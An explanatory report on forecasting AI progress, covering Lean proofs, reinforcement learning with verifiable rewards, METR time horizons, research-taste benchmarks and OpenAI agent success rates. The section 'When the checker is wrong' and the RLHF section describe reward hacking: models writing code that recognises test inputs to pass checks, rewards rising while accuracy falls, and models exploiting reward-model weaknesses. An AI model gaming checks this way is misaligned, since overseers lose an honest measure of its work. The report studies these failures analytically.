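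Mathematical proofs can be judged almost as strictly as games of Go. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer can check every step, and a proof passes or fails regardless of how persuasively it is written. Checking only the final answer is a much weaker test. LGS reported that o1 reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question of the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates.

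Lean has no equivalent of an opponent, so something else has to choose what to prove. Zhao and colleagues mention one solution, a 2024 system called Minimo, which trains one agent to propose conjectures and another to prove them. But Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving, and Gwern doubted that any automatic test could distinguish a valuable theorem from a valid but pointless one. This objection is stronger against using AI as a mathematician than against using theorem proving to train AI. AlphaZero learned from its games against itself even though most of them were of no interest to anyone.

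A strict judge can be a problem early in training. Gwern argued that if developers accepted only complete Lean proofs from the start, models might produce no successes to learn from. As with StarCraft, developers can make the start easier. They can first accept any solution with the right answer, then require rigorous proofs once the model can produce some.

In November 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a test of LGS's argument. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct. Alpöge said that a human guided the approach until near the end.

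LGS's warning was conditional, so we can't tell from the proof which part was wrong. The Riemann hypothesis may have been closer to the training problems than LGS suggested, or Claude's training may not have depended on people supplying the answers. We also can't conclude from the proof that self-play produced the necessary skill. But anyone who took the warning as a reason to expect no AI proof of the hypothesis turned out to be wrong within two years.

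### Does skill in one game carry over?

The 2026 textbook *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that game-playing AI could be both general and strong. Only the learning method was general, though. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the network that had mastered Go couldn't play chess.

A language model uses the same network for every task, which gives skills a better chance of carrying over from one task to another. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on Python tasks raised the 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1. Zhao and colleagues contrast this 15-point gain with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on human-written coding problems. Part of the difference comes from the starting models, because most of the comparison models began as a version of Qwen that was already much better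 at mathematics. The two that began as the same model used in *Absolute Zero* gained 3.6 and 4.6 points.

That better version of Qwen, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, scored 37.0 in mathematics, only about two points below the self-taught model. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to use mathematical knowledge the model already had. Three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better than the self-taught model, scoring from 41.6 to 45.8. So the experiment is good evidence that practice in one checkable subject helps in another, but weak evidence that self-play can take a model far beyond its pretraining. It didn't test work that no program can check.

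*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a forum post from before the Riemann proof, describes two possible results of training models on checkable mathematics. The training might lead only to dull Lean proofs that settle conjectures without new ideas, which would speed up research a little. Or models might keep getting better at conceptually new mathematics, in which case they might do the same in other fields, including AI research. The Riemann proof makes the first outcome look less likely, though how much less depends on how new its ideas are. Even in the second case, the step from mathematics to other fields needs separate evidence, because skill in one field may not carry over to another. AlphaZero, for example, far surpassed human players in Go but learned no chess from it.

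## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and work that cannot be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has produced much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Most work cannot be checked this way. A forecaster who extrapolates from RLVR to all of AI research, or to office work in general, therefore assumes either that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over or that developers will find something else to reward.

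### One training step

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the goal of RLVR as choosing the model's parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)].

Here x is a problem from the training set, y is the model's answer and r is the score from the checker. In the simplest case, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known solution. For programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. E is an average over problems and over the different answers the model may give to each.

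A popular way to pursue this goal is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The checker gives two answers a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0, so the average is 0.25.
2. The training program subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. Right answers get +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. These numbers are called advantages.
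3. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on how much any probability can change keeps the step small.
4. The updated model writes new answers to the next problems.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess earns as much credit as a sound derivation. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some checkable tasks are therefore still too hard for a model to learn this way. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole code repositories. After several attempts the training was stable, but the model still wasn't learning, and Verma had it learn from a stronger model instead.

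### What more computation buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how scores rise during this kind of training. Pretraining loss falls along a power law, but they found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

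R₀ is the score before training, C is the computation used, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

As an illustration, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1 would score 24% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. Each of those two tenfold increases adds 16 points, but the next adds only 3. A forecaster who had only the first three scores might reasonably draw a straight line through them and so overestimate the fourth.

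Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier part, so developers can estimate the ceiling before a run gets there. Some choices in the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Each curve therefore applies to one model trained with one recipe, and a company that changes either will get a different curve. The curve also covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it doesn't show how well the model would do other kinds of work.

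Companies can increase the computation they use for RLVR by shifting it from other training, but only up to a point. If reinforcement learning takes up 2% of a company's training computation, raising that share to half multiplies it by 25. After that, shifting computation can at most double it again, and further growth requires more chips. A trend fitted while companies were moving computation into reinforcement learning will probably overstate how fast it can grow later.

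Better methods can offset some of this. According to a report Verma cites, the team behind the Qwen models used on-policy distillation to reach a top mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation. In this method, a stronger model grades each token of the answers produced by the model being trained. But the company training the best model has no stronger model to use.

### New abilities or better odds?

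*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it mostly does not. The paper compares models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better on a single attempt than their base models, which are the same models before this training. As the number of attempts increased, up to hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

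An extreme example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt. It scores 2% with one attempt per problem but 99% with 256. Training then makes it always succeed on half the problems and never on the rest, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The trained model is far more useful, but it has gained no solution the base model couldn't find, and has lost some. Verma sides with this view in a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

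Critics replied that base models can score well on pass@k by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as right only if its reasoning was also right. By this measure, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models even with many attempts. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reports that after much longer training on more varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that its base model got wrong on every attempt.

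Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Where and What to Reward* that their trained models beat the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32. On another mathematics test, RLVR cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%. Formatting errors were already rare before training, so the model learned more than how to format its answers. But 32 attempts are too few to test the claim of Yue and colleagues, because their base models often needed more than that to catch up with the trained ones.

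The dispute matters less for many practical purposes than for extrapolation. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand attempts to one in two makes the model nearly usable for the job, even when nothing can pick out the correct answers. But if RLVR mainly raises the odds of solutions the base model can already find, gains will run out once those odds are high, and further progress will need a better base model. A forecast based on RLVR would then depend on pretraining as well. The longer runs in *ProRL* suggest that this limit is not absolute, though they don't show how far training can push past it.

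### When the checker is wrong

An automatic check does not guarantee that a model learns the intended skill. A programming checker, for instance, tests a program on certain inputs. Because training rewards any program that passes, a model can learn to write one that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs but would not work on anything else.

Cheats make up a larger share of rewarded attempts on harder problems. Suppose a model cheats successfully on 3% of its attempts at any problem. If it also solves an easy problem honestly 60% of the time, about one in twenty rewarded attempts is a cheat. If it solves a hard problem honestly 1% of the time, three in four are cheats, so training mostly teaches it to cheat. Developers therefore need better checkers as they move to harder tasks, but checkers for those tasks are often the hardest to write.

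Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A forecaster who had only the reward curve would have seen steady progress. In another project, Verma trained a model to search for information, using a reward with several parts. The model learned to exploit the combination, so Verma had to make the reward depend on getting the answer right. Developers can often repair a reward this way once they notice the problem, if they have a separate, trustworthy measure of success.

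### Four ways to lack a signal

An ungrounded domain is a field of work in which no quick and reliable signal says whether an answer is right. People use the word for at least four different situations:

| What is missing | Example | What could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic checker | Is this explanation clear? | Human graders, or a model trained on their ratings |
| Quick feedback | Will this research programme pay off? | Past cases, early indicators |
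| An agreed standard | Is this philosophical argument good? | Ratings from people who largely agree |
| A result without physical work | Does this alloy resist corrosion? | Simulators, automated laboratories |

If a task lacks only an automatic checker, the problem is mostly the cost of human checking. A reader can tell within a minute whether an explanation is clear, and a company can pay readers to judge many explanations.

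Slow feedback is harder to fix with money. The training runs by Yin and colleagues went through 60 rounds of answering and updating in about three hours. If the results of each round took three months to arrive, the same training would take 15 years. Hiring more graders wouldn't help, because each round needs new answers from the updated model, and the results of those answers would take another three months. The developer can instead train on past decisions with known results, but the model may have read about those results in pretraining.

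Physical tests can give clear results but too few of them. Nobody disputes whether the alloy corroded, and a test might take only a day. But each of the 60 rounds used 1,024 answers, about 61,000 in total. A laboratory that tests 100 samples a day would need 20 months to check that many. More laboratories would shorten this, so the delay depends on how fast people can build them and on how good simulators become.

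Where people share no standard, developers can still train a model to agree with a chosen group, but they can't easily tell whether a model that disagrees with the group is better or worse than its members.

Many of the tasks that matter most to forecasts about AI research combine several of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a research direction as an example of work to which reinforcement learning is hard to apply. The results may take years, researchers disagree about which results would be worth having, and they rarely find out what the rejected directions would have produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two examples from AI safety. Researchers have to forecast the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, and they have to decide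 whether a model is being deceptive, which means attributing beliefs and intentions to it. They could check the forecasts by waiting, but they might never find out what a model believed.

Designing a good test for AI systems is an easier case. No program can check whether the test is good, but experienced evaluators can read the design and try it out. The kind of signal that is missing therefore matters a great deal to a forecast, because developers can hire graders much sooner than they can speed up a result that takes years.

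### Rewarding what people prefer

The usual substitute for a checker is a reward model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the standard method. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training fits a score r to each answer so that

probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

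If answer 1 scores one point higher than answer 2, people should prefer it 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, that rises to 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 5 means that people would probably choose the answer over one that scored 4, not that the answer is good.

Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As Liu and colleagues point out, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model. This reduces the drift, but also limits how much the model can learn from the reward. A checker for mathematics can have loopholes too, but it doesn't become less accurate just because the answers are unlike any that human raters saw.

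### Do the skills carry over?

The weakest sense in which training can carry over is that a model does well on new problems of the kind it trained on. Zhu and colleagues proved statistical guarantees of this for models trained on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge questions and database queries. They compressed the changes that training had made to each model into very few bits, too few to hold a memorised list of answers. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the base models and within 6–11% of the trained models' scores.

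The guarantee covers only problems from the same source. Zhu and colleagues can extend it to another source if they have a set of problems from that source with a way to score the answers, which ungrounded domains usually lack.

Yin and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on transfer to open-ended work. Earlier comparisons had changed both the training questions and the reward method, so nobody could tell which mattered. Their experiment varied the two separately. Each run started from the same 4-billion-parameter base model and used 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from the web on many subjects, or ordinary conversation. The reward came either from a checker that had the right answers or from a reward model that was not given them.

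The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a mathematics test, and the win rate against another model's answers on two tests of open-ended conversation.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
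| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A model trained on conversation, with no right answers to check against, did almost as well on MATH500 as one trained on mathematics with a checker. The checker still helped somewhat on the harder AIME problems.

Models trained with a checker scored no higher than 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a conversation benchmark, and those trained with a reward model on only mathematics prompts did little better. The best results came from training with a reward model on open-ended prompts.

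More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size, was trained with a checker on 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many as in these runs. It scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests. In terms of the four premises, the driver grew without raising the measure. With a reward model, by contrast, scores on open-ended tests kept rising as Yin and colleagues added conversation prompts and trained for longer.

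Training on mathematics with a checker did improve conversation, producing 45% of the best run's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard, so a forecast of no improvement would have been badly wrong. Much of this gain may have been easy to achieve, because the base model was very poor at conversation and almost any training that taught it to give a complete, sensible answer would have helped.

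There are also reasons for caution about the reward model's success. The judge in both conversation tests was another AI, which may favour the same kinds of replies as the reward model. Yin and colleagues checked whether training had simply made answers longer and more elaborately formatted. After adjusting for length and formatting, a large gap remained on Arena-Hard, 77.0 against 62.8. Smaller reward models also worked nearly as well. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and good conversation is very different from good research. People could supply enough comparisons to train the reward model because readers can quickly recognise a helpful reply. No similar supply of trustworthy comparisons exists for choices of research direction.

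The best models' results are consistent with limited transfer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with less checkable answers. It saw no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, which is a setup recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

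### Measuring research judgement

Skill at research beyond carrying out instructions is often called "research taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. The benchmark gives the model the problem, so it measures only the design and interpretation of experiments.

TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks that resemble research at AI companies. The model being tested chooses the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and reports back. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

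The score is a computation multiplier, so a researcher who matches the expert's result with half the experimental computation scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 2.3, which means it would need about 17 chip-hours to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95% interval is wide because there were only eight tasks. It runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which is equivalent to needing between 35 and 9 chip-hours. A run by the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as a run by an expert.

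According to Sherburn, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores on the tasks have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if extra computation brings less and less improvement late in a task. A model that ends up slightly ahead of an expert may then have passed the expert's final score much earlier, so a small gain in score becomes a large gain in computation saved. The multiplier is more useful to someone who thinks the supply of chips for experiments will limit AI research, while the scores, which show no acceleration, are more useful for predicting how good the results will be.

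TasteVal shows that AI can now exercise one part of research taste. It doesn't settle whether AI can acquire taste in ungrounded work, because each task has a numerical score and the model sees the results of its experiments as it goes.

Baig and colleagues tested a different part of taste, the ability to tell good research proposals from bad ones before anyone has tried them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with an agreed winner. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

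Guessing would score 50% on average, but with 92 pairs it could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Fable 5's result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, though clearly below the human estimate. Small tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking of models changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

The labels are also limited because they record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out both proposals in each pair to see which produced more. If a model detected a real flaw that the researchers had missed, the test would count its answer as wrong. But human judgement is the only available standard for such work, and Baig and colleagues probably removed many of the researchers' guesses by selecting confident judgements.

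METR's test results support the same conclusion as TASTE. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR was also using a set of rated conceptual arguments in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

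METR then included tasks that require judgement in a wider report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, again relaying MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Accounts of the report differ on whether the number was really zero, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. Experts can judge evaluation designs fairly quickly, so slow feedback can't entirely explain a poor result on this task. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

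Some of the gap between these results may come from differences between the tests rather than from a lack of judgement. TasteVal gives a model days of work and many chances to correct itself, whereas TASTE has it choose between two documents. The more obvious explanation is that models do well when they can learn from experiments and badly when they have to judge an untested idea.

Efficient experiments can also make up for poor choices. A company whose AI can't tell which of two proposals is better can try both. That takes twice the computation, but an AI that is 2.3 times as efficient as an expert would still use slightly less than the expert needs to try one. This works only if the results show which proposal was better, and the computation grows quickly when choices follow one another. Trying both options at each of ten successive choices means following 1,024 paths. If agreement with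 the labels in TASTE meant being right, and each choice were independent, a researcher who was right 77% of the time would get all ten right in 7% of projects, and a model that was right 60% of the time would do so in 0.6%.

Poor judgement of untested ideas is therefore a plausible but unproven bottleneck in automating AI research. A critic who relies on it can say what is missing, but a single result on 92 pairs doesn't show how fast models are improving at it. If a model trained only on checkable tasks reached 77% on a fresh and larger set of proposals, that would be strong evidence that skill gained on those tasks transfers to judging untested ideas. If a company reached that score by training on thousands of researchers' ratings, it would have worked around the bottleneck with a method that a forecast based on RLVR doesn't include.

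## Long tasks and the gap between tests and real work

An AI research project can take months, and an AI that makes a fatal mistake every few hours is unlikely to finish one, however good its ideas are. METR's time horizon, the usual measure of how long a task AI can complete, has grown exponentially for years, so forecasters like to extrapolate it. But METR's test tasks are tidier than most jobs, and figures from inside OpenAI suggest that AI agents doing real work are reliable only on much shorter tasks.

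### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. To find out how long each test task takes a person, METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and times them (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

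Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α reflects the AI's ability, and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β).

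*tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a logistic curve with a slope, β, of about 0.56 per doubling of task length. On this curve, GPT-5's success rate would fall gradually, from 64% on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon to 36% on tasks twice as long and 24% on tasks four times as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though readers often think it means how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, because the people it times know little about the project beforehand. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

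### How fast horizons are growing

In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days (about 6.4 months), but since 2023 it was 131 days (about 4.3 months). The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. That update also added more open-ended tasks and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America.

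A forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to go from a 12-hour horizon to one of a working month, or about 167 hours.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 months |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 14 months |

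Some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's old suite, with an error range of 129 to 211 days. With the new suite it is 131 days, only just inside that range. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who treats the shorter doubling time as an acceleration in AI progress is partly extrapolating a change in the test.

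The horizons are much less certain than the trend. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

The intervals get wider as models solve more of the test's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few unsolved tasks left, the test can hardly distinguish a good model from a much better one. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

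If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a forecast that starts from a horizon of 5.3 hours reaches a working month in 21 months, while one that starts from 66 hours reaches it in 6. Uncertainty about a single model's horizon therefore moves the forecast date by more than a year, even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

### Testing the trend

METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact, even if only a few people attempted the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with uncertainty in those estimates included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

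An error like that doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If the true horizons are all 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, they still grew by the same factor from last year to this year.

Failed attempts by people have a similar effect. METR averages only the times from successful attempts, although a task that half the people gave up on is probably harder than those times suggest. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

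The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to check. The measured horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If typical professionals would need twice as long as METR's testers on the longest tasks, there were 8.7 doublings, or one every 4.0 months. The measured trend would then be slower than the true one.

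Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula, which reflects this assumption, with a flexible curve (a spline) and fitted it to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The spline predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

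AIs found half-hour tasks only slightly harder than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability could make an AI's horizon seem to increase sharply.

This changes the estimates for models of GPT-4's generation but hardly affects those for the strongest AIs in the data. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their finding is a problem for anyone extrapolating it beyond about 30 hours, where METR's January tasks end. Another flat stretch beyond that point would make horizons jump again, while a steep one would slow their growth, and nobody can tell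 which to expect without testing AI on longer tasks.

AI companies can also raise their scores by training on tasks like METR's. Most of the original tasks between one minute and 16 hours came from a collection called HCAST, whose makers published a description of every task. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, notes that many of those lasting a few hours are hacking puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which companies can easily imitate in training. If they do, horizons on METR's suite will grow faster than the ability to do long tasks in general. This could happen without anyone intending to cheat, since companies have good commercial reasons to train models on programming.

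Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that they were about the same for mathematics as for software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because AI was bad at seeing what was on it. If horizons double every seven months, that gap amounts to a lag of three to four years. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, so this looks more like a delay than a permanent limit. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time a task takes humans poorly predicted whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon means little for work of that kind.

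### How reliability falls with length

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement but too low for most jobs. As Epoch AI has pointed out, the horizon depends strongly on the success rate one asks for. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this, in which an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through h hours, it has a 25% chance of getting through twice as many. In general,

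chance of success = 2^(−t/h),

so the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p). For an AI with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, this gives:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

Under this model, halving the failure rate doubles every horizon. The 99% horizon is about 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it lags by about six doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every 131 days. The 80% horizon lags by seven months.

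A constant failure rate fits the real data only roughly. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon, it implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. Actual success rates are lower than it implies on short tasks and higher on long ones.

The most likely reason is that an AI fails much more often on some tasks than on others of the same length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every such task, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the AIs. An AI's runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% under a model in which runs are independent and only task length matters.

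A mixture of easy and hard tasks also explains why the 80% horizon is so short. Suppose an AI fails at a constant rate during any given task, but its 50% horizon is one hour for half of its tasks and eight hours for the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 2.4 hours and its 80% horizon is 37 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. If the failure rate were the same for every task, the ratio would be 3.1. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5, so its tasks presumably varied even more in difficulty.

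For GPT-5, METR's curve gives a 99% time horizon of about 30 seconds, while a constant failure rate gives about 2 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. It finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and expects higher success rates to follow the same pattern. If that is right, requiring higher reliability delays the forecast date by a fixed number of doublings but doesn't stop progress.

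### Splitting up long projects

An AI may not need a one-year horizon to complete a one-year project. Cotra argues that few tasks take a year in the way that debugging one fault takes an hour. Most long software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks each, and teams already divide them up. In the extreme case, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But AI agents can keep far more detailed records than people have the patience to keep.

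Assuming a constant failure rate, splitting a long project into pieces helps an AI only if something checks each piece and the AI redoes the ones that fail. An AI with a 12-hour horizon has about a 1% chance of completing an 80-hour project alone. Each of ten 8-hour pieces has a 63% chance of success, so the chance that all ten succeed is still about 1%. If failed pieces are caught and redone, the AI needs an average of 1.6 attempts per piece and finishes the project after the equivalent of about 127 hours of work.

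This works only if each piece can be reliably checked, which is again a problem in ungrounded domains. A second attempt must also have a fair chance of success, but GPT-5's results suggest that an AI that fails a task once will often fail it every time. If an AI couldn't do 15% of pieces, only a fifth of ten-piece projects would consist entirely of pieces it could do. People could still do the pieces the AI couldn't and give it the rest, so AI would speed up projects long before it could complete them alone.

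### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave outsiders a detailed look at how AI agents perform in real research. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without human help, and how long each task would have taken a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's formula to those figures, assuming that every task in a band has the band's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

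| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success on the shorter band doubled in seven months, and success on the longer one nearly tripled, but the agents were still far from reliable. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because an agent that completes some multi-day tasks may still fail most half-day tasks.

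Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, emphasizes the 75% failure rate on this core engineering work. AI is supposed to be good at writing such code, so the contrast isn't simply between programming and judgement. One possible explanation is that training runs show clear signs of trouble, while code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system, but the success rates alone can't confirm this.

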